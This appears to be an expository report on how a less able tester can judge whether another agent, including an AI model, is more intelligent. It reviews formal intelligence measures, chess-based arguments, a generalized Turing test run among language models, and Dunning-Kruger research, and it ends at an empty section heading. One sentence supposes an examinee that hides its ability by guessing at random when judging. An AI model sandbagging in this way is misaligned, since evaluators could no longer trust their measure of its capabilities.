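# Testing whether another agent is more intelligent than oneself

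## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent sometimes needs to know whether another agent is more intelligent than it is. A teacher may suspect that a pupil is more intelligent, and a company that trains AI models has to find out what its newest model can do. In this report, the tester is the agent that wants to know, and the examinee is the agent it wants to know about. Either may be a person or a machine. The tester cannot observe intelligence directly, so it has to estimate the examinee's ability from answers, moves and results. Psychologists have worked on this kind of estimate for more than a century in the field of psychometrics, but mostly with testers who knew the answers to their own questions. The estimate is harder to make when the tester may be less intelligent than the examinee.

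Testing whether another agent is more intelligent than oneself looks hopeless at first, because the tester seems to need the right answers to mark the other agent's work, and a tester that knew every right answer would not be the less able of the two. If it does not know the answers, a brilliant reply and confident nonsense may look the same to it. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell someone who pretends to be a doctor from a real one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), took up the question as the "novice/expert problem", asking whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts to believe. A scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with the scientist's own. Novices can't do this because they have no opinions on the subject worth comparing.

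Goldman did not claim to have solved the problem, but he pointed to a similar case that is clearly not hopeless. A juror who saw nothing of a crime can still assess the witnesses by finding out whether each one was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. A later reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes the same distinction between settling a disputed issue oneself and assessing the people who testify about it. It calls settling the issue oneself extremely unpromising, because experts have a large advantage from their training. A tester often has more to work with than a juror, because it can set tasks and observe the results as well as listen to claims.

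### Four results a test might give

"Is the examinee more intelligent than the tester?" runs together several questions, and good evidence on one can be poor evidence on another. A test might show any of the following:

1. The examinee can do something that the tester cannot.
2. The examinee ranks higher overall.
3. The examinee is ahead by a certain amount.
4. The examinee will stay ahead in situations that nobody has tried yet.

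One success can show that the examinee can do something the tester cannot, provided that it was not due to luck or outside help, but it shows little else. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than its owner, but owners don't consider it more intelligent than themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) gives a similar example from chess in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in the online wiki Arbital. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not physically knock the board over.

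An overall ranking therefore requires a range of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts. Formal definitions of intelligence are attempts to provide both. Measuring how much more intelligent one agent is than another requires more information, just as the order in which runners finish gives their ranking but not the winner's margin. A clock can measure that margin in a race, but most mental tests have nothing as straightforward.

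The guarantee is different in kind because no list of past successes logically implies the next one. A tester can grow more confident by collecting more successes on more varied tasks, but anything stronger requires an argument about how the examinee works. Goldman's definition of an expert shows how easily people mix the four in ordinary speech. His expert must have more true beliefs on a subject than the great majority of people, which is a ranking, and must also pass some absolute threshold of knowledge. The expert must also be able to reach true answers to new questions, which is a claim about cases not yet seen.

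### Reliability and validity

The tester usually has to infer any of these results from a score. A test's reliability is the extent to which it gives the same result when repeated. Its validity is the extent to which it measures what its makers say it measures.

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) gives a small example of reliability. He compared schoolboys' marks on different examination papers in the same subject and found an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Whole examinations correlated with one another at 0.95. Spearman concluded that examination papers were far more consistent than teachers' impressions of which children were bright, but he added that this did not show whether the examinations tested the right kinds of intelligence.

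Poor reliability does a particular kind of damage, which Spearman demonstrated with a rifle range. A man and a woman each shot several times at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at only 0.36, while his hits correlated with hers at 0.52. Taken at face value, 0.52 suggests that they were aiming at rather different things. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

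$$\frac{0.52}{\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.36}} \approx 1.00$$

The corrected figure correctly shows that both had aimed at the same bands. So two unreliable tests can seem to disagree about who is more able even when they measure the same thing. However, the correction applies to the relation between two sets of scores and cannot remove the noise from one examinee's score.

A language model might get the same high score every time it took a mathematics exam, yet the score might not be a valid measure of its arithmetic. When an exam bans calculators, the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's score on such questions would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

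A test can be reliable and still be wrong, which matters especially when the tester is weaker than the examinee. Suppose the tester marks from an answer key that it wrote itself, and the key is wrong on the hardest questions. It will mark the same correct answers wrong on every repetition, so the test will look perfectly reliable while penalising the examinees who know more than the tester does.

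Reliability is somewhat harder to establish for language models, because a change of wording that a person would barely notice can change the answer. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls for consistency across prompts that mean the same thing, as well as across repeated runs. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, have been less rigorous in practice. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and just over half of the articles gave any evidence of validity.

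*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to reliable estimates of capability, and that many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should improve the estimate even if each is flawed. This holds when the flaws are independent of one another. If every test uses easy numbers, averaging the scores will not reduce the error this causes.

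### The general factor in people

An overall ranking would be much easier to reach if agents good at one task tended to be good at others, which is true of people. Spearman compared boys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their skill at telling two musical tones apart. Every pair of these measures correlated positively, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for music and telling tones apart. He inferred that all of them drew on a "common fundamental Function". Psychologists now use the term general factor, or *g*, for the statistical factor that accounts for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. The correlations have held up far better than Spearman's explanation of them. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic, showed that the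 same pattern could arise without a single common ability if each test drew on its own sample of many small abilities. Later researchers found that they needed further factors besides *g* to fit the data. More important for a tester, *g* describes how members of a population differ from one another. A pattern found in schoolboys therefore gives some reason to expect that a person who is good at Latin will be good at algebra too, but much less reason to expect the same of a machine.

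### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Chess is the usual example of why the tester's position is better than the paradox suggests. Suppose that a weaker player could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That player could choose the move Deep Blue would make at each turn, and would then play as well as Deep Blue and not be weaker. So a weaker player cannot predict all of a stronger player's moves, but can still predict their own loss with great confidence.

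Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the state of mind of someone who can't predict a more capable agent's moves but is confident of the outcome they lead to. The term honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The argument fails in very simple games such as noughts and crosses, where a player may already know the best move in every position and nobody can do better. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the companion entry on the limits of prediction (which also apply to an agent that designs its own successor), objected that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. The reader granted that this would take an unfeasible amount of time,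 and the argument is about what the weaker player can predict unaided and in the time available.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) used an imagined chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G", to explain what it means to believe that one player is better than another. An amateur can only guess at the best move in each position and would make the same guess for either player, so believing that Kasparov is better does not change the amateur's prediction of any move. It does lead the amateur to expect that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov wins. The more probability the amateur puts on those positions, the better the amateur believes Kasparov to be. Yudkowsky compared this with being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger expects to reach the airport because the driver wants to get there and knows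 the way, even though the passenger cannot predict any of the turns.

The amateur can also use outcomes as evidence. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate without understanding any of the moves that led to it. Suppose that, leaving draws aside, the amateur at first thinks it equally likely that the players are evenly matched or that Kasparov wins three games in four. Kasparov then wins ten games in a row. The chance of that is $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, if the players are evenly matched, and $0.75^{10}$, or about 1 in 18, if Kasparov wins three games in four. The odds are now about 58 to 1 that Kasparov is the better player. The same calculation works when the tester is one of the players and keeps losing.

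An agent's surprising moves are a much poorer guide to its intelligence than its results. Arbital imagines a program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities that an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves in that position. The observer therefore makes the same predictions about each program's next move. But when Deep Blue plays an unlikely move, it has rated that move above every alternative, including the one the observer thought best, so the observer has probably missed something and should expect to do worse. When RandomBlue plays an unlikely move, it has probably blundered. A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, another of Yudkowsky's posts, made much the same point about an opponent who moves at random, whose moves one cannot predict but whom one expects to beat. A tester who cannot follow what an examinee is doing has therefore learned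 very little from that alone about the examinee's intelligence.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether a predictable end reached by unpredictable steps has much to do with intelligence. One gave the example of a pinball, which everyone knows will end up in the hole even though its path can't be calculated. Another replied that the odds on each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but the odds on each of Kasparov's moves don't tell us who will win. The comparison with a thermostat is harder to dismiss. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C through unpredictable weather by switching the heating on and off at unpredictable times. A reader argued that this isn't mysterious, because the system chooses its actions to produce the result. That seems right, and it means that a steady outcome shows only that something is acting to produce it. To count as evidence of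 high ability, the outcome must also be hard to bring about. A win against a strong opponent meets that condition, because the opponent is trying to prevent it.

The tester usually also has to know what the examinee is trying to do, or it cannot tell success from failure. But Arbital suggests that people who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that its makers were highly intelligent even without knowing what the machine was for, because moving electricity efficiently is useful for almost any purpose.

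A long run of wins can show a weaker observer that one chess player is better than another, and the proportion of wins gives some idea of the margin. But it doesn't show how well the winner would do at anything else. Many tasks also have no final position that determines a winner, and for some of these the tester can rely on answers being easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm them with one multiplication.

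## Deciding what "more intelligent" means

Before running any test, a tester has to decide what would count as more intelligent. Suppose agents A and B each try a maze and a card game, both scored from 0 to 1. A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, while B scores 0.5 in both. If the maze counts for two-thirds of the total and the card game for one-third, A is ahead by 0.67 to 0.50. If the weights are reversed, A's total falls to 0.43 and B is ahead. The agents tie when the maze has a weight of 3/7. A tester who picks the weights after seeing the scores can therefore make either agent the winner, and more testing would not settle which agent is ahead, because the scores are not in dispute.

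Researchers have proposed several ways of fixing the ordering in advance, and each requires the tester to know something different.

### Weighting every computable environment

The best-known proposal comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions that psychologists had given and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

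$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
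- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.

The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

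Legg and Hutter defend these weights by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The expected answer to an intelligence test question about what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Because simple environments get more weight, agents score higher on average if they favor simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. The objection seems right, at least when the tester has a particular purpose. Occam's razor is advice about what the agent being tested should believe, and it gives a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems no reason to care most about the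 environments that happen to have short programs.

The formula does rank simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and picks the best one nine times out of ten. The definition also suits a weak tester in one respect, because each environment calculates its own rewards. The tester needs no answer key and can set a maze that it could not solve itself. It also doesn't have to guess the examinee's goal, provided the examinee is trying to earn the reward.

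The tester cannot calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, the tester would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The tester would also have to add up results from infinitely many environments. To estimate the score, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a usable test. They describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a tester can get closer to the true value with more work but never reaches it in a finite time.

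### The choice of reference machine

More fundamentally, the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Changing the reference machine changes every environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines, but even a very small change can reverse a ranking. Suppose only the maze and the card game counted. If the maze's program is one bit shorter than the card game's, the maze gets twice the weight and A is ahead. On a machine where the card game's program is one bit shorter, B is ahead.

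Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of two agents can change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the tester chose among simple reference machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect can be extreme without that restriction. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that earns the highest possible score when the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure. It describes an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. A reference machine can be chosen to give this environment nearly all the weight, in which case AIXI scores close to 0 and an agent that takes a different first action scores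 close to 1. The paper also proves that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, comes close to the top score on some reference machine.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good general test of what makes a reference machine natural. Requiring it to translate easily to and from a standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard.

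A tester has to favour some environments over others to rank agents at all. Equal weights are mathematically impossible with infinitely many environments, because they would add up to infinity or to zero. With finitely many, Hibbard (2008) used a "no free lunch" theorem in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* to show that all agents do equally well on average over every possible environment. For each environment that rewards turning left, there is another that is identical except that it rewards turning right.

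### Letting the environments vote

Legg and Hutter's formula adds up an agent's rewards across environments, so a huge lead in one can outweigh small deficits in many others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) ignores the size of each lead. It compares two agents by holding an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more there, or for a tie. Alexander argues that the size of a reward means little, since multiplying every reward in an environment by 10,000 doesn't change the task.

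Counting the votes is harder than it looks. Suppose that three environments rank three agents as follows:

- The maze ranks A first, then B, then C.
- The card game ranks B first, then C, then A.
- A language task ranks C first, then A, then B.

A then beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. The majority verdicts form a cycle, so nobody is the most intelligent. They violate transitivity, the property that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in the theory of elections, implies that with finitely many voters, any method that produces a consistent ranking and meets two mild conditions of fairness must let a single voter dictate the result.

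A dictator would be a poor way to compare intelligence, because a single environment would decide the result. Alexander proves that no single environment is enough in his setting, where neither agents nor environments act at random. If an agent does well in a given environment, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by repeating a fixed list of the first agent's actions and ignoring everything it sees, just as a pupil can do well by memorising last year's exam answers if the teacher sets the same exam again.

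With infinitely many voters, however, a fair method exists. It specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. Any set that contains a winning set must also win, and the environments shared by two winning sets must form a winning set. If all the environments are split into two groups, exactly one group must win, and the empty set never wins. Mathematicians call such a collection of winning sets an ultrafilter. Under these rules, for any two agents, either one is ahead or they are tied. The ranking is also transitive, because if A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on every environment the two sets share, and those shared environments form a winning set.

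Alexander also proved a result about teams. A team here is a single agent that waits for its first observation, then acts as A if the observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. Replacing both A and B with more intelligent agents produces a team that ranks above the old one. It is an open question whether the same holds for Legg and Hutter's measure.

No tester could apply the method behind these theorems, because mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but also that nobody can write one down. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so the ranking depends on the choice of ultrafilter, much as it would otherwise depend on the choice of weights. The method also treats teams oddly. Suppose A is brilliant in the even-numbered environments and hopeless in the odd ones, and B is the reverse. A team of the two is brilliant everywhere,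 yet it ranks equal to one of its members, because only one of the two groups of environments can be a winning set. Alexander describes his comparisons as "rather monolithic", which seems fair. They are useful because they show that a complete and consistent ranking is logically possible, and how much such a ranking has to leave out.

### A ladder of harder opponents

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Bill Hibbard (2011) objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments, whereas people give one another more credit for solving harder problems. Nearly all of an agent's score comes from a finite number of simple environments, and success in the rest, which are usually harder, adds almost nothing. Hibbard also objected that the measure counts rewards from the first step, which leaves an agent no time to learn.

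Hibbard instead measures an agent's intelligence with a guessing game. In each round an opponent, the "evader", picks 0 or 1, and the agent tries to pick the same digit. The agent passes against an evader if, after some point, it predicts every digit correctly. Hibbard sorts the evaders into levels by how much computing they may do before each move, and each level includes all the evaders from the levels below. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it passes against every evader.

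Hibbard proved that for any limit on computing time, some agent learns to predict every evader within the limit, and some evader escapes every agent within it. So there is no highest level, and any agent whose computing time stays within a broad class of limits has a definite level. He also gave a version for simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Here the level is the number of states allowed. A successful agent keeps a list of every possible evader at that level, copies the prediction of the first one on the list, and crosses off any that turn out to be wrong. The list is finite, so the mistakes eventually stop. Within a level, agents whose mistakes stop sooner rank higher.

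The tester no longer has to choose a weight for each environment, but it must choose how to space the levels. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) calls Hibbard's way of measuring the growth in computing time "somewhat arbitrary" and sets out other methods that give different measures. The tester must also run the evaders, which quickly becomes impractical as they gain states. An evader with three states has 46,656 possible sets of rules, and one with ten states has about $10^{26}$. The requirement to pass against every evader is also severe, because an agent that predicts everything at level 50 except one evader from level 3 remains at level 2. The levels also measure only one skill, predicting sequences, which depends heavily on raw computing power. Hibbard accepts this, and suggests that one could also grade environments by Levin complexity, which accounts for a program's running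 time as well as its length.

### Measuring how unlikely the result was

Yudkowsky's proposal starts from what the agent achieved. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he imagines listing every possible outcome and ranking them by how much the agent wants each one. The tester then counts how many are at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the outcome that actually happened:

$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

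An agent has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power if only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the one it got. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

The tester must know the examinee's goal to use this formula, and guessing it afterwards can produce a falsely high score. Suppose somebody flips a coin 30 times and gets an ordinary-looking string of heads and tails. Any particular string has a chance of about one in a billion, so a tester who decides afterwards that the person wanted exactly that string would credit them with 30 bits for a result that came from chance. Yudkowsky proposes that the tester use some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and some to infer how powerful it is. These inferences must then predict further results well enough to justify the added complexity of assuming that a mind is at work.

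Even with a known goal, the figure depends on how the tester counts the possibilities. Opening a lock with a four-digit code counts as about 13 bits, and one with a six-digit code as about 20, even if the agent found both codes written down. A commenter on the post similarly complained that the measure does not account for how many attempts the agent needed and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Another asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, since rich people also get things that would otherwise be very unlikely. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also takes into account the resources an agent uses and the range of tasks it can handle. This is closer to what people mean by the word, but a tester who wants to combine bits from a maze with bits from a card game must still decide how much weight to give each.

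### Passing for the other agent

A more recent proposal uses no tasks. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Dan Mitropolsky's post *What is Intelligence?* (March 2026) extends the test to any two agents, A and B. B is the judge and talks to a partner who is equally likely to be another copy of B or A pretending to be B. If B can do no better than guess, apart from some small margin, then A ranks at least as high as B, because A must be able to do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell. A ranks strictly higher if B also fails to pass as A when A is the judge.

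This suits a weak tester unusually well, because the tester can act as B. It needs no answer key or list of environments, only knowledge of how it would behave itself. But it can establish only half of the result alone. To show that the examinee is strictly more intelligent, the tester must try to imitate the examinee and rely on the examinee's verdict. An examinee that wanted to hide its ability could guess at random when judging, and the two would be rated as equal.

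Failing the test proves little about an agent's intelligence. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that asks for a password known only to copies of itself. An agent that had never met B would fail however intelligent it was. The paper therefore tests a version in which A can question a copy of B beforehand. In one small experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro always fooled Claude Opus 4.6 when it had asked at least one question, but did not when it had asked none. An agent can also pass because the judge is poor. In the same experiments, Ministral 8B, a small model, failed to spot Gemini almost every time, however long they talked. Judges also relied heavily on manner. About 88 percent of the conversations that the researchers could classify included at least one question about identity, style or similar habits,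 while about 63 percent included one about substance, such as mathematics, logic or facts.

The relation is transitive only under certain conditions. Even if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may not be able to imitate C, because A has only been shown to satisfy B, and C may ask different questions. Mitropolsky wrote in the March post that transitivity was "tricky to prove" and proved it for a special class of agents in a modified test. The later paper proves it for the ordinary test if, among other things, B as judge sometimes asks its partner to imitate C, and B can closely reproduce C's behaviour as a judge. The margins for error also add up along the chain. If B can tell A from itself only 1 percentage point more often than chance, but asks for an imitation of C in one conversation in ten, that 1 point becomes 10 in the comparison between A and C.

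Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 of these games among nine language models. When they required the judge to do no better than chance, the relation was just under 60 percent transitive. Some of the failures may be noise, because they estimated each judge's success rate from 50 to 80 games, and a judge facing a perfect imitator would still score above chance nearly half the time. Transitivity rose as they relaxed the threshold, but it was bound to, because at the loosest setting every agent passes against every other. They also calculated each model's average score across the group. These averages always produce a ranking, but they depend on which models are included.

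### When the weights do not matter

A tester can sometimes rank two agents without choosing weights. If A had earned 0.6 in the card game instead of 0.2, it would have beaten B in both environments and would be ahead whatever the weights. In general, A is ahead under every set of positive weights if it does at least as well as B in every environment and better in at least one. When each agent wins in at least one environment, which one is ahead depends on the weights. Comparing agents without choosing weights therefore gives a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked.

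This rule gives no answer if the tester counts every computable environment. Leike and Hutter proved that, in that setting, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. If two agents behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives one the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Excluding complicated environments does not solve this, because the environment in their proof is quite simple. So the tester has to limit the environments to some that matter for its purpose before it can get an answer that holds whatever the weights.

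If abilities were unrelated, requiring one agent to win every task would leave most pairs unranked, even with a short list of tasks. With ten tasks and two agents picked at random, the chance that one of them wins all ten would be about 1 in 500. The general factor found in people suggests that the odds are often better. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.5, towards the lower end of what Spearman found among schoolboys. The chance that one agent wins all ten then rises to 2 in 11. Correlation helps more when agents are compared by total score. If two testers each used five different tasks and weighted them equally, they would agree about which agent was ahead in about 81 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if abilities were unrelated, which is good enough for a rough ranking.

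Language models seem to show a similar pattern. Mitropolsky and colleagues compared their results with three public leaderboards. One, the Artificial Analysis index, combines several benchmarks, LiveBench sets fresh questions, and Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer. These were the positions of the six models that appeared on all three, out of those in the study:

| Model | Artificial Analysis | LiveBench | Arena |
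|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ten of the fifteen possible pairs come in the same order on all three leaderboards. Gemini, for example, was ahead of DeepSeek on all three, so it ranks higher however the leaderboards are weighted. But each leaderboard has a different model in first place, so we can't say which was the most intelligent without first saying what the models are for. These six models are also similar systems that developers train for many of the same uses. As with the general factor, the correlation between leaderboards may not extend to a machine built differently.

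## Judging by impression

The easiest way to compare another agent's intelligence with one's own is to watch it or talk to it and form an opinion. People do this with one another all the time, and their opinions are more accurate than guesswork. The usual worry is that people can judge those less able than themselves but become less accurate as the other person's ability rises.

### Levels above one's own

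In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Yudkowsky turned this worry into the rule that people can't distinguish between levels too far above their own. He recalls someone who earnestly called him really bright and said he "ought to go to college". He suggests that everyone more than about one standard deviation above the observer may start to blur together, but calls this figure a "cool-sounding wild guess". Most IQ tests set the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out scores are, at 15 points. For an observer with an average IQ of 100, the blur would therefore begin at 115 and cover about one person in six.

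The essay's evidence is anecdotal and partly circular. A friend, Mike Li, was awed by a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and admitted that Yudkowsky did not make the same impression. Another acquaintance rated the mathematician John Conway above Yudkowsky after working on a problem with Conway at a summer camp. If these two were well below the people they ranked, their rankings contradict the rule. But Yudkowsky takes Li's awe as a sign of Li's own ability, and no anecdote can count against the rule without a separate measure of the observer's ability.

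Even if the rule is right, observers may be able to tell that somebody is more intelligent than they are. An observer who can't tell an IQ of 130 from one of 150 might still know that both are higher than their own, but couldn't rank the two people or estimate the margin. Mistaking them for average would be a worse error.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers later tried to define a level by what the observer can understand. Someone one level up has ideas that the observer can follow but could not have produced, and someone two levels up has ideas that the observer cannot follow. This would explain why higher levels blur together, since an observer who can follow neither of two ideas cannot tell which is deeper. Other readers found problems with the definition. Two friends may each have ideas that the other could not have had, which would put each a level above the other. People can also come to understand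 most ideas with enough study. But the definition identifies what matters, which is how much better people are at following ideas than at producing them.

### Marking with one's own answers

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed in *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999) that the skill needed to answer a question is often the same skill needed to judge an answer. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), Dunning gives the example of grammar, where people use the same knowledge to write a correct sentence as to check someone else's. People who lack that knowledge make mistakes and fail to notice them. A language model that marks a stronger model's answers may have the same problem. The proposal doesn't cover every task. People who can't sing in tune can often hear that a singer is flat, and a chess novice can recognise checkmate.

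Kruger and Dunning tested the idea on 84 students at Cornell University, who took a 20-question grammar test. A few weeks later they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each received five other students' papers, which reflected the range of scores in the class, and estimated how many answers in each paper were correct. The top group's estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom group's at 0.37. The top group was wrong by about 1.8 questions per paper and the bottom group by about 3.5.

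After seeing the other papers, the students estimated their own standing again. The top group, which was actually at the 89th percentile on average, raised its average estimate from the 70th to the 80th. The bottom group, which was actually at the 10th, went from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. The students in the bottom group had not noticed that most of the papers they had just read were better than their own.

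A correlation of 0.37 still means that the weaker students had some idea of who had done well. The study can't show whether they were poor judges of everybody or only of people above them. The weaker students averaged 9.2 correct answers, compared with 13.3 for the class and 16.4 for the top group, so they were mostly marking better papers than their own, while the top group was mostly marking worse ones.

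A later experiment, which Dunning describes in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, comes closer to testing whether people can judge someone more able than themselves. Participants looked at logic tests that other students had completed and estimated the scores. They easily recognised a student who had got 4 out of 20, but typically thought a student with a perfect 20 had got only 12 or 13. Offering participants up to $50 for correct answers did not improve their estimates.

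Dunning's explanation is that people mark an answer wrong when it differs from their own. To see how much this could explain, suppose a tester gets 13 of 20 five-option questions right and gives the examinee a mark whenever their answers match. A perfect paper matches the tester's only on the 13 questions the tester got right, so it gets 13 marks. The marks for other papers depend on which questions the tester and examinee get wrong. The table shows the average result if, when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option one time in four.

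| Examinee's true score | Marks if both fail on the hardest questions | Marks if errors fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 | 4 |
| 13 | 14.75 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 14 | 10.75 |
| 20 | 13 | 13 |

If errors are random, better papers still get more marks, although the gaps between them shrink. If the tester and examinee both fail on the hardest questions, marks rise until the examinee is as good as the tester and then fall. In both cases the tester underrates the perfect paper, because it would give its own paper 20. Both cases also produce marks close to the two results that Dunning quotes, so only the scores in between could distinguish them. Real testers should do somewhat better, because they often know when they are unsure and sometimes recognise a right answer.

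### The statistical objection

Most of the argument about Kruger and Dunning's work concerns how people judge themselves. Their best-known finding, the Dunning–Kruger effect, is that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most. Critics reply that this pattern can appear even if everyone is equally bad at judging themselves. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is between the 12th and 13th, would overestimate by more than 50 points, while the top quarter would underestimate by more than 20. The guesses in the grammar study were nearly as uniform, at the 61st percentile for the bottom group and the 70th for the top group.

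Luck adds to the pattern, because students who have a bad day are more likely to end up in the bottom quarter, and their opinion of themselves may not fall with their score. The limits of the scale also matter, because a student who scores 97 out of 100 has far more room to guess too low than too high. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) builds a model around these limits and closely reproduces the predictions that 665 students in Moscow made about their exam grades, without assuming that weak students had less insight.

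Dunning replied that correcting for luck in exam scores barely reduced the overestimation, and that critics still had to explain why people's estimates are so weakly related to their performance. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) showed that people's prior beliefs about their ability could produce the effect even if everyone were equally good at noticing errors. But a model in which weak performers were worse at noticing errors better fitted the paper's data from about 4,000 participants.

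In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues separated the two explanations more directly. They asked 151 students and graduates to solve puzzles by choosing the missing shape in a pattern, and to rate their confidence after each answer in the main set. They measured skill on a separate set of puzzles, so that the same luck could not affect both measures. Weaker solvers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but this did not account for their overestimation. They were also less confident than the strong solvers.

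The objection has little force against the study in which students marked other people's papers. The researchers compared each estimate with somebody else's score, so a marker's own bad luck could not have created the error. In Powell's interview *David Dunning* (2024), Dunning complains that critics tend to focus on the first two of the four studies in the 1999 paper, and this one, on grammar, was the third. McIntosh and colleagues even support the part of the theory that matters most to a tester, since their weaker solvers had less information about which answers were right. They consider this unsurprising, because people who don't know enough to find an answer will usually not know enough to check it. But the weaker solvers used the information they had about as well as the stronger ones did. This suggests that a weak tester might judge quite well if it had better information than its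 own answers.

### Judging strangers from one-minute videos

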